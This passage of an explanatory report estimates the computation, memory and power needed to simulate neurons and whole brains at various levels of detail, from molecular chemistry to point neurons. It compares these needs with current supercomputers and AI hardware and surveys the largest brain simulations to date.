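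Neural activity can also switch on genes in the nucleus. The cell copies these genes into messenger RNA and uses the RNA to build proteins, which can change how the neuron responds over several hours. Modellers treat each stage as a chemical reaction with its own rate. The range of timescales makes this difficult to simulate, since one hour contains 144 million of NEURON's default time steps.

### How chemicals spread and react

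The standard equation for chemistry in space is the reaction–diffusion equation:

∂c/∂t = D∇²c + R(c).

Here c is the concentration of a substance at some point. The term D∇²c describes diffusion. It is positive where the concentration is lower than in the surroundings, so the substance flows in, and the diffusion constant D sets how fast it spreads. R(c) is the rate at which reactions add or remove the substance. The cable equation for a passive dendrite has the same form, with voltage in place of concentration, λ²/τ in place of D, and a leak of −V/τ as the reaction.

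For calcium, R(c) includes terms for channels, pumps and binding. If a protein binds calcium, the binding terms are −k₁cb + k₂m, where b is the concentration of free protein, m is the concentration of protein with calcium attached, and k₁ and k₂ are measured rates. The protein then needs its own equation. Leaving the protein out would cause large errors, because most calcium does not stay free for long. In a spine modelled in *Calcium Input Frequency, Duration and Amplitude*, 34,560 calcium ions entered after one synaptic input, but no more than 421 were free at any moment.

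Bartol, Keller and colleagues (2015) used a diffusion constant, D, of 220 square micrometres per second for calcium in *Computational reconstitution of spine calcium transients from individual proteins*. The time a particle takes to diffuse a distance x along a dendrite is roughly x²/2D, so a free calcium ion takes about 0.6 milliseconds to travel half a micrometre but 23 seconds to travel 100 micrometres. Voltage spreads much faster. Its equivalent of D is λ²/τ, where λ is the length constant and τ is the time constant. With the λ of 195 micrometres that Gidon and colleagues measured and a τ of 20 milliseconds, this is nearly 9,000 times larger than D for calcium. Compartments of 20 micrometres may be short enough for voltage, but calcium can differ greatly between neighbouring spines.

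Programs solve this equation much as they solve the cable equation, but they divide the cell into small blocks instead of compartments and store one concentration per substance in each block. In a very small space, modellers often assume that everything is well mixed and drop the diffusion term.

### When there are only a few ions

A concentration is an average, and averages can mislead when a space contains very few molecules. The resting concentration of free calcium in the model by Bartol and colleagues is 0.1 micromolar. McCabe and colleagues give 0.04 cubic micrometres, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ litres, as the volume of the smallest spines. The number of free calcium ions in such a spine is the concentration times the volume times Avogadro's number:

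10⁻⁷ × (4 × 10⁻¹⁷) × (6.02 × 10²³) = 2.4 ions.

The figure of 2.4 ions is an average, since a spine always contains a whole number of ions. If ions come and go independently, the spine has none about 9 per cent of the time and five or more about 10 per cent of the time. If a store released its calcium whenever the spine contained at least five free ions, it would never open in the averaged equation, where the level stays at 2.4. In the spine it would soon open by chance, and the calcium it released could open other channels.

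Real receptors do not depend on ion numbers this neatly, but the problem does arise in practice. McCabe and colleagues describe a study in which only a model with random fluctuations could reproduce the calcium bursts seen in experiments. *Discrete-State Stochastic Models of Calcium-Regulated Calcium Influx and Subspace Dynamics* gives an even more extreme case from heart muscle. Each cell has about 20,000 tiny spaces where calcium enters, and at rest each space contains an average of 0.6 free calcium ions. Averages work well for more plentiful substances. *Spines slow down dendritic chloride diffusion and affect short-term ionic plasticity* reports similar results from simulating chloride in dendrites with both methods.

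The usual method for small numbers of molecules is the Gillespie algorithm, which simulates one reaction at a time. Suppose the spine now contains two calcium ions. Pumps remove each ion at 100 per second, and new ions enter at 240 per second, which gives the long-run average of 2.4. The total rate of events is 2 × 100 + 240 = 440 per second. The program draws a random waiting time with an average of 1/440 of a second, or about 2.3 milliseconds. It then picks the event at random: an ion enters with probability 240/440 or leaves with probability 200/440. It updates the count, recalculates the rates and repeats.

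A program can represent space by dividing the cell into small cubes. Molecules react only with others in the same cube and jump at random to neighbouring cubes. Alternatively, the program can follow each molecule on its own random path. Either way, computation grows with the number of events. *BiPSim* puts the number of random events in one replication cycle of a whole cell at more than 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, too many to simulate individually. Modellers therefore use averaged equations for abundant substances and simulate individual random events only for scarce ones.

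STEPS, a widely used simulator, originally treated every molecule as a point. *STEPS 4.0* explains that this does not work for a vesicle 40 nanometres across. Gallimore, Hepburn and De Schutter (2020), in *A realistic spatial model of the complete synaptic vesicle cycle*, extended STEPS to model vesicles as spheres that take up space as they move through the cell and can merge with its membranes.

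### Simulating every atom

All these methods rely on measured or estimated reaction rates. Molecular dynamics instead calculates the motion of individual atoms. At each step, the program adds up the forces on every atom from its neighbours, works out the acceleration and moves the atom slightly. The steps must be shorter than the fastest vibrations of chemical bonds, so they usually last one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). At two femtoseconds per step, a microsecond takes 500 million steps and a one-millisecond spike takes 500 billion. Simulations of large systems therefore rarely get beyond microseconds.

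The number of atoms is less of an obstacle than the number of time steps. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* lists simulations with hundreds of millions of atoms, including parts of cells and a virus particle, but notes that the method covers only short periods of a cell's life. Some researchers reduce the computation by merging groups of atoms into single beads. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a bead model of a very simple bacterium, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. To keep the model manageable, its builders halved the cell's diameter, which reduced its volume to about an eighth of the real cell's.

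### The proteins in one bouton

To simulate a synapse molecule by molecule, a modeller has to know which molecules it contains. In *Composition of isolated synaptic boutons reveals the amounts of vesicle trafficking proteins*, Wilhelm, Mandad and colleagues (2014) counted the proteins in an average bouton from adult rat brains. They broke up the tissue and collected boutons that had pinched off and resealed. They used antibodies to measure 62 proteins and mass spectrometry to estimate about 1,100 more. Together, these proteins made up 88 per cent of the protein weight in the sample. Only about 58 per cent of the particles in the sample were boutons, so they corrected for the rest.

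Wilhelm and colleagues then combined the counts with electron microscope reconstructions of 65 boutons and images of each protein's location. From these they built a three-dimensional model of one bouton, with 300,000 protein molecules of 60 kinds.

The counts suggest that the bouton could run short of proteins for recovering vesicles before it runs short of proteins for releasing them. It had 20,000 or more copies of each protein that fuses vesicles with the outer membrane, and one fusion needs only one to three. It had about 4,000 copies of clathrin, which helps pull the membrane back in. Since each new vesicle needs at least 150, the bouton could recover only about 7 per cent of its vesicles at once. A model with an unlimited supply of vesicles would therefore overestimate how long a synapse can keep up rapid release.

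However, the bouton model is static. It provides the numbers and positions of proteins needed to start a simulation, but not the rates at which they react.

### A bacterium simulated through its whole life

The most complete simulations of a living cell are of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced to 493 genes. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of one about 400 nanometres across, with more than 77,000 proteins and 503 ribosomes (the machines that build proteins). The model included 7,765 kinds of molecule and intermediate, and more than 7,200 reactions. It simulated genetic processes as random events and metabolism with equations for average behaviour.

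The three-dimensional version simulated only the first 20 minutes of the cell's life, and this took 8 to 10 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Thornburg and colleagues ran it for eight cells. For complete life cycles, they used a version with no spatial detail. In that version, 174 of 207 cells survived, and the rest ran out of a molecule they needed to take up sugar. The surviving cells doubled their surface area in 97 minutes on average, while the real bacterium divides in about 105 minutes.

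Four years later, the group simulated the whole cell cycle in three dimensions, including growth, DNA copying and division. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also reproduced measurements such as the number of ribosomes and the lifetimes of messenger RNA. *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026) gives the computing time as four to six days on two GPUs for each cycle, and 15,000 GPU hours for all 50 runs. The simulation therefore ran 55 to 80 times slower than the living cell. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that one GPU handled the DNA and the other everything else, and that the simulated cycle's length was on average within two minutes of the real cycle's.

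The researchers repeatedly refined the model against experiments, so this match, though impressive, is not a pure prediction. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026) explain in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* that the simulation also needed an added force of about 12 piconewtons, which does not exist in the cell, to separate the two copies of the chromosome. In a later model of the chromosome alone, they got the copies to separate without this force, provided that enough of the DNA was drawn into loops.

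By a rough estimate, a neuron has nearly 300,000 times the volume of the bacterium, even without its axon. The bacterium, a sphere with a radius of 200 nanometres, occupies 0.034 cubic micrometres, slightly less than the smallest dendritic spines. The rat bouton contains about four times as many protein molecules as the entire bacterium. The estimate for the neuron assumes 10,000 micrometres of dendrite, 1 micrometre thick, and a cell body 15 micrometres across, which together occupy about 9,600 cubic micrometres.

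Neurons also have a nucleus and organelles that bacteria lack. Yeast cells have these too, and the same research group has started to model yeast cells one system at a time. In *Spatially resolved reaction–diffusion modeling reveals effects of intracellular spatial heterogeneity*, Wu, Spindler and colleagues (2026) simulated the genes that let yeast use the sugar galactose, with 39 kinds of molecule and 75 reactions. The position of the organelles affected the outcome. When only ribosomes attached to the endoplasmic reticulum could make the protein that carries galactose into the cell, less of the protein reached the outer membrane.

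### A piece of dendrite with its organelles

Bartol and colleagues produced one of the most detailed simulations of a piece of neuron with organelles inside. From electron microscope images of a block of hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, they reconstructed two pieces of dendrite with 88 complete spines, including the endoplasmic reticulum and mitochondria. They added receptors, calcium channels, pumps and calcium-binding proteins, then tracked individual molecules with a program called MCell. Calcium moved in time steps of 0.1 microseconds, or 10 million steps per simulated second, 250 times as many as NEURON's default.

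Bartol and colleagues tested whether proteins that biochemists had studied separately could together explain the calcium signals in living spines. After a spike travelled back into the dendrite, the simulated signals matched real ones in size and timing. The researchers got this match by adjusting nine parameters within the range that experiments allowed. The known proteins are therefore enough to produce the signals, but the match does not prove that every value in the model is correct.

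The organelles did only part of their normal work. The endoplasmic reticulum had pumps to take up calcium, but the model's list of molecules includes no ryanodine receptors to release it in bursts. The mitochondria took up space without producing energy. A separate NEURON model with 164 compartments supplied the voltage, which could affect the chemistry but not respond to it.

Even this simulation covered very little of a neuron. Its 88 spines would hold less than 1 per cent of the 10,000 synapses on the example neuron. If its two pieces of dendrite were each about 6 micrometres long, their combined volume without spines was roughly 24 cubic micrometres, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the volume of the neuron in the estimate above.

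## How many variables and operations a human brain would need

The computing needed to simulate a human brain depends mostly on the level of detail. A simulation that treats each neuron as a point takes about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for every second of brain activity, while one that follows every molecule takes about 10⁴³.

The table assumes 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, or 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total, which is near the top of the usual range. It gives the speed a computer would need to keep pace with a living brain in floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second, or FLOP/s. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

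| Level of detail | Parts to update | State variables | Memory (petabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 7 | 10¹⁹ |
| Five-compartment neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 4.3 × 10¹¹ compartments | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| One compartment per synapse | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ compartments | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 69 | 10²¹ |
| Chemistry in 50-nanometre cubes | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ cubes | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4.5 million | 10²⁷ |
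| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 7 × 10²⁵ | 300 billion | 10⁴³ |

The memory figures are based on four bytes per variable, except the estimate for single molecules, which comes from Sandberg and Bostrom and is based on 31 bytes per molecule.

### Point neurons and five-compartment neurons

The two levels that need the least computation follow scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. In one, every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, and each synapse produces a response that rises and decays. In the other, every neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and the synapses also have short-term plasticity. In the table, a simple synapse is assumed to need two state variables and ten operations per millisecond, and one with short-term plasticity twice as many of each.

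Synapses account for nearly all of the computation. Five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments in each of 86 billion neurons take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 3 per cent of the total. A modeller can therefore give every neuron a few compartments with little extra computation, but adding one variable to every synapse takes another 3.4 petabytes of memory.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates in its online summary that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The memory figure is lower than the table's, possibly because it assumes fewer synapses. The neocortex, which is most of the cerebral cortex, has an estimated 164 trillion synapses. With that number in place of 860 trillion, the table's method gives 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

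Neither scenario includes long-term changes in the synapses, so a person simulated this way could not form lasting memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without any synaptic change would resemble a severely confused patient with amnesia. Simulating long-term changes requires at least one more variable per synapse.

Simple synapses also need much less computation, because a program can ignore them between spikes. Exponential decay has an exact formula, so when a spike arrives, the program can calculate how far the synapse's response has faded. Neurons recorded in human patients often fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second at baseline, so most synapses would need a few updates per second instead of a thousand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven method reduces the computation by several orders of magnitude. It works poorly for Hodgkin–Huxley compartments,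 whose voltages and gates change continuously, and it saves less computation in a dense network with many spikes.

### One compartment for every synapse

A detailed electrical simulation gives each synapse its own compartment, as in the earlier example of a single neuron. At Izhikevich's rate of 1,200 operations per millisecond for a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, the whole brain needs

86 billion neurons × 10,000 compartments × 1.2 million FLOP/s ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s.

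With 20 state variables in each compartment, the program must store 1.7 × 10¹⁶ numbers.

Izhikevich's rate is too low for these compartments. Their 20 variables might need five times as many operations as the original four, and NEURON's default time step is a quarter as long as the one Izhikevich assumed.

The number of compartments, on the other hand, is too high. Most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few synapses each. Ten thousand compartments per neuron is about right for the cortex, where 16 billion neurons share 164 trillion synapses, or roughly 10,000 per neuron. If the cerebellar neurons have 100 compartments each, the brain's total falls to about a fifth of the original figure. With all three corrections, the estimate is 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so 10²¹ is a reasonable round number.

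Sandberg and Bostrom give 10²² FLOP/s for this level, but their own inputs give 10²¹. They list 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per millisecond. To get 10²², they multiply the operations per millisecond by 10,000 time steps per second instead of by the 1,000 milliseconds in a second. Their figure for a network of point neurons is ten times too low. They print 10¹⁸, but 10¹⁵ connections, with ten operations each per step and 1,000 steps per second, need 10¹⁹.

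Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the roadmap's estimates as a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The low end is for a model that merges neurons into 100 million groups, and the high end is for one that tracks the locations of protein complexes throughout the brain. The roadmap's estimate for simulating single molecules is far above this range. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered three levels of detail most plausible: point neurons (10¹⁸ FLOP/s), detailed electrical models (10²²) and models that include metabolism (10²⁵).

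### Chemistry throughout the brain

A chemical simulation has to cover the brain's whole volume. Sandberg and Bostrom divide it into small cubes called voxels. If each side is r metres long, the number of voxels is

1.4 × 10⁻³ ÷ r³,

where 1.4 × 10⁻³ cubic metres, or 1.4 litres, is the volume of the brain. For voxels of 10 micrometres they state a result of 1.4 × 10¹⁸. This is a slip, since the formula gives 1.4 × 10¹², the number they use elsewhere in the roadmap. With the wrong figure, a coarse grid would have over a thousand times as many elements as the detailed electrical model. With the right one, it has about 600 times fewer.

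Voxels of 50 nanometres are small enough to show what happens inside a dendritic spine, while voxels of 10 micrometres are much too large. Dividing the brain into 50-nanometre voxels gives 1.1 × 10¹⁹ of them, and tracking 100 substances in each takes 1.1 × 10²¹ variables.

The time step depends on how fast the substances diffuse. During a step of length Δt, a fraction DΔt/h² of a substance leaves through each of a voxel's six faces, where D is the diffusion constant and h is the length of a side. If 6DΔt/h² is greater than 1, the program removes more of the substance than the voxel contains. With the diffusion constant that Bartol and colleagues used for calcium, 220 square micrometres per second, the longest safe step is

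0.05² ÷ (6 × 220) seconds ≈ 1.9 microseconds,

or about 530,000 steps per second. Updating one substance in one voxel takes about ten operations, mostly to compare it with the six neighbouring voxels. The total is

1.1 × 10²¹ × 530,000 × 10 ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s.

Larger molecules diffuse more slowly than calcium, so they allow longer time steps. If 90 of the 100 substances diffuse ten times more slowly, the total falls to 1.1 × 10²⁷. Chemical reactions add more operations, so 10²⁷ is more likely to be too low than too high.

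This result depends heavily on the size of the voxels. Doubling the length of each side leaves an eighth as many voxels and a quarter as many time steps, so the computation falls by a factor of 32. A simulation with voxels 500 nanometres on a side would take about 10²² FLOP/s, ten times as much as the detailed electrical model.

Very small voxels are also a wasteful way to represent scarce substances. At calcium's resting concentration inside a cell, a 50-nanometre voxel contains 0.0075 free ions on average, so only about one voxel in 130 contains any. A program that tracked the ions one by one would store far fewer numbers.

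To simulate a brain molecule by molecule, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10²⁵ molecules, 1,000 operations per molecule at each step and 10¹⁵ steps per second, for a total of 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Most of these molecules are water. A program that tracked only proteins individually and used averages for everything else would need far fewer operations. At the protein density of the simulated bacterium described earlier, the brain would contain about 3 × 10²¹ protein molecules. Moving each one 10 million times per second, the rate Bartol and colleagues used for calcium, would take 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s, assuming perhaps 100 operations per move.

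### Metabolism, glia and the body

Critics who mention a neglected process rarely estimate how much computation it would add. For metabolism, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10²⁵ FLOP/s by tracking 100 metabolites in each of 10¹⁶ compartments, with 10,000 updates per second. But they also note that the body's metabolites mostly change over seconds or longer. If 100 updates per second were enough, the estimate would fall to 10²³ FLOP/s.

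Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, release chemicals that affect nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that simulating glia in as much detail as neurons would increase the memory needed at least tenfold. The computation needed would increase much less, because calcium signals in glia take seconds.

Neurons can also affect each other through the electric fields around them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest modelling these fields on a grid of 10-micrometre voxels, which would take around 10 terabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of what the detailed electrical model would need.

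A simulated brain also needs some kind of body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a moving body, and several times that for surroundings convincing to all the senses. Together these need less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power needed for the point neurons.

### Possible states and state variables

A brain simulation has to track only the brain's current state, not every state it could be in. No computer could list all the possible states. Even if every synapse were simply strong or weak, 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses would have 2 to the power of 8.6 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, a number with about 260 trillion digits.

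A simulation calculates each state of the brain from the one before, so it does not have to list every possible state. One extra synapse doubles the number of possible states but adds only about ten operations per simulated millisecond. At NEURON's default of 40,000 steps per second, a simulation of an 80-year life would pass through about 10¹⁴ states. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 2 to the power of 100 billion possible states, and it can run because it too calculates only the states it passes through.

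The number of combinations matters for some other tasks. Proving that a simulated brain could never have a seizure might mean checking a vast number of states. Calculating the exact probability of every possible outcome of random chemistry might too, which is why the Gillespie algorithm follows one random history at a time. The large quantum states described earlier are a real exception.

The number of operations can grow faster than the number of variables, depending on how the variables are connected. If every compartment directly affected every other, the program would have to calculate about 7 × 10²⁹ pairwise effects at each step. In a real neuron, a compartment exchanges current only with its neighbours, and synapses link particular cells. Influences that reach many cells at once, such as hormones and electric fields, don't need a separate calculation for each pair. The program can add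 each cell's contribution to a shared concentration or field, then use that value to update the cells it affects. The dense coupling between scales that Milinkovic and Aru describe could therefore require much more computation, but the program would not have to go through every combination of states.

### The largest computers of late 2026

The world's fastest ranked supercomputer is LineShine, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack, the standard test for the TOP500 list. Counting arithmetic alone, LineShine would simulate one second of brain activity in about 4 seconds using point neurons, nearly 8 minutes at the detailed electrical level, and about 14 years for chemistry in 50-nanometre voxels. At the level of single molecules, it would need 144 years for one femtosecond-long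 step.

AI companies have much more computing power than this. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same ranking, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI hardware equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 15 million could perform about 1.5 × 10²² per second, or 15 times what the detailed electrical model needs.

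But 16-bit numbers are too coarse for voltages. Near −60 millivolts, the standard 16-bit format can only store values about 0.03 millivolts apart. The patch of membrane in the first worked example rests at −70 millivolts, and from −60 it would move only 0.0125 millivolts toward rest in one of NEURON's default steps. The computer would round this change to zero, so the voltage would stay at −60 instead of returning to rest. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic avoids the problem, but an H100 performs it about 15 times more slowly than 16-bit arithmetic.

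Electrical power is also a constraint. El Capitan, the American supercomputer in second place, draws about 30 megawatts and performs roughly 60 billion operations per second for each watt. At that efficiency, a real-time simulation would need about 170 megawatts for point neurons and 17 gigawatts for the detailed electrical model. Simulating chemistry in 50-nanometre voxels would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is nearly 5,000 times the world's electricity production and a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

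The brain runs on about 20 watts. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that the brain consumes 20 to 25 per cent of the body's energy. A person who uses 2,000 kilocalories a day consumes 97 watts on average, of which the brain uses 19 to 24. The detailed electrical simulation would therefore use nearly a billion times as much power as the brain, though a simulation this inefficient could still be accurate.

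### Memory and data transfer

For many computers, memory would be a tighter limit than speed. El Capitan could do the arithmetic for one simulated second of the detailed electrical model in under 10 minutes. But the model needs 69 petabytes of memory, and Zanichelli and colleagues put El Capitan's fast memory at a little over 5.4 petabytes, so even the starting state would not fit there.

Moving the data is often harder than storing it. At each time step, the processor has to fetch a compartment's 20 variables from memory, update them and write them back, which moves 160 bytes for perhaps 100 to 600 operations. An H100 can perform about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

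A million H100 chips would have about 80 petabytes of memory, enough for the detailed electrical model, and theoretically enough arithmetic speed to run it in real time. But moving all the variables in and out of memory 10,000 times per second would require transferring 1.4 × 10²¹ bytes per second, and the chips can transfer only about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. The simulation would therefore run about 400 times slower than a living brain. Because spikes take time to travel between cells, a program could avoid part of this slowdown by loading one neuron into the small, fast memory on the chip and advancing it several steps before moving on to the next.

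Tests of supercomputers show a similar gap. The Linpack test reuses each number it fetches many times. Another test, HPCG, solves a problem in which each element interacts only with its neighbours, much like the compartments of a neuron. LineShine scores 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on HPCG, 1 per cent of its Linpack score. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) shows the same gap for El Capitan, which scores 1.74 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ on Linpack. If brain simulation were equally inefficient, LineShine would need about 13 hours to run one second of the detailed electrical model.

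The gap between calculating speed and memory has widened. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak calculating speed has tripled every two years over the past two decades, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold every two years. From Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 to El Capitan twenty years later, calculating speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory capacity only 540-fold.

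Some engineers build chips specifically for networks of point neurons, with memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 such systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain and about 6,700 to match the number of synapses.

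### Running slower than real time

Sandberg (2014) points out in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power. It is still an emulation, and if its simulated surroundings slow down by the same factor, nothing inside the simulation reveals the delay.

A slow simulation is less useful, though. At 400 times slower than life, a minute of simulated thought takes nearly 7 hours, which would make conversation with someone outside impractical. Twenty years of simulated experience would take 8,000 years. This speed might be enough to study how a drug affects a few seconds of brain activity, but it would be too slow to study how a child learns to speak.

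Running a simulation slowly also allows longer delays in the links between computers. Signals in the fastest axons take at least a millisecond to cross the brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. Sandberg and Bostrom infer that the processors for a real-time emulation should be no more than 300 kilometres apart. If the emulation ran 400 times slower, the processors could be anywhere on Earth as far as this delay is concerned. Running slowly doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the program still has to store the whole state of the brain.

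### Forecasts

Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, expects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034 and of a marmoset brain around 2044. A simulation of a human brain would probably come later. The forecast uses trends in supercomputers and in classifying cells, mapping connections and recording neural activity.

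Computing requirements alone would not delay a mouse-brain simulation until 2034. Even with 10,000 compartments in each of the brain's 70 million neurons, the simulation would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 56 terabytes of memory. Existing supercomputers exceed both figures, but at the speed LineShine reaches on the HPCG benchmark, the simulation would run about 40 times slower than real time. Researchers would also still need the biological data to specify the model.

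In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated two trends in the price of computing. The faster trend implied that a billion dollars would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in about 2008, and the slower one in about 2023. The slower trend was close, since El Capitan passed that speed in 2024 and machines of its class cost about $600 million. On that trend, a billion dollars would buy 10²² FLOP/s in 2049, or the corrected figure of 10²¹ about six years earlier. AI chips are ahead of this schedule, but only in low-precision arithmetic.

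Sandberg later ran 100,000 random scenarios with different assumptions about the level of detail, the budget, and progress in computing, brain scanning and neuroscience. Half of the scenarios that produced a human emulation did so before 2064. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases and neuroscience in 35 per cent. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough. Sandberg warned that these results largely reflect the guesses behind them, so they are more useful for identifying which obstacles matter than for predicting dates.

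Investment has since moved towards AI. 翁 reports that only 27 of the 500 supercomputers on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. All 500 together reach 1.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of what the detailed electrical model needs. The AI computing power that companies add each quarter, by contrast, is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10²⁷ operations per second in about 12 years. With chips as efficient as the H100, that would take some 700 terawatts, around 200 times the world's electricity production, so growth will have to slow long before then unless chips become far more efficient.

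### Physical limits

Physics limits how fast matter can compute, but brain simulations fall far below that limit. Sandberg cites Hans Bremermann's calculation that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. A more realistic design, with single atoms as bits, could reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, a tonne of matter would be fast enough to simulate every molecule in a brain.

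Heat is a more serious problem. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erases 32 bits, the detailed electrical model needs at least 90 watts, and chemistry in 50-nanometre voxels needs at least 90 megawatts. Simulating every molecule would need at least 9 × 10²³ watts, about 5 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Today's supercomputers use more than 100 million times the minimum energy per operation, and nobody knows how much of that gap engineers can close. In theory, a computer that never erased information could avoid this limit, but no practical machine works that way.

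Existing hardware can simulate point neurons and five-compartment neurons on the scale of a human brain, at least slowly. The detailed electrical model is beyond any supercomputer on the TOP500 list, mainly because it needs too much memory, but about a fifteenth of the world's AI chips would be enough to run it. Simulating fine-grained chemistry throughout the brain is impossible with any technology that people could power today, although no physical law rules it out. No conventional computer on Earth could ever simulate every molecule in real time, and even a run a million times slower would need more power than all the sunlight reaching the planet provides.

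The number of variables therefore defeats brain simulation only if a faithful copy needs fine-grained chemistry or individual molecules throughout the brain.

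## The largest brain simulations so far and the measurements they lack

Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. They have also simulated a whole mouse cortex using branching neurons with ion channels, but nobody has yet simulated as many neurons as a human brain has in that much detail.

The table lists the most important recent runs. A node is one of the linked computers in a supercomputer. A run 32 times slower than real time takes 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

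| Model and year | Neurons | Synapses | Detail per neuron | Machine and speed | Comparison with biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of rat cortex, Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | Many compartments, with ion channels | IBM Blue Gene, slower than real time | Several experiments on brain slices and living animals |
| Part of the worm *C. elegans*, 2024 | 136 | A few thousand | Many compartments, with ion channels | An ordinary computer is enough | Crawling towards food |
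| Fruit-fly brain, 2024 | 140,000 | About 50 million | Point neuron | An ordinary computer is enough | Feeding and grooming, with new experiments on flies |
| Human brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neuron | 14,012 GPUs, 120 times slower | Brain scans at rest and during a visual task |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments, 15 kinds of ion channel | 145,728 nodes, up to 32 times slower | Cell properties and wiring only |
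| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point neuron | 32 GPUs, 15 times slower | Resting activity under light anaesthesia |
| Human brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neuron | 18,432 nodes, no published slowdown | General features of epileptic activity |

### Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex

Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss university, to build a mammal's brain in software cell by cell. By early 2008 the team had a working model of a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, and Markram told the magazine *Seed* that they only had to scale it up. In a 2009 talk, he predicted that simulating a human brain would take ten years.

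In 2015, Markram and colleagues published a reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. It contained 31,000 neurons, roughly one in 6,000 of those in a rat's brain.

The team had traced the shapes of about a thousand real neurons. They sorted cells into 55 types by shape, and into 207 by shape and electrical behaviour, then filled the volume with copies in realistic proportions. They had no wiring diagram, so they used an algorithm to find places where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. This produced far too many contacts, so the algorithm deleted some until the density of boutons and the number of synapses per connection matched measurements. Experimenters had measured only a small fraction of the 3,025 possible pairings of a sending and a receiving cell type, counting the 55 types by shape, so the team set the connection strengths for the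 others by general rules.

The finished model reproduced the results of several experiments without further tuning, which suggests that sparse data and good rules can recover some of a circuit's behaviour. But each neuron had only about 1,200 synapses, because the model included no axons from outside the simulated tissue.

A later version covered eight regions of the cortical area that processes touch, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. It reproduced five published studies of rodent cortex, though the modellers still had to supply artificial input in place of the missing brain areas. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 without having simulated a whole brain in this detail, and a new foundation, the Open Brain Institute, took over its work. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram had helped to launch with similar ambitions, had ended a year earlier. According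 to Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, the project largely failed despite considerable public funding.

### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

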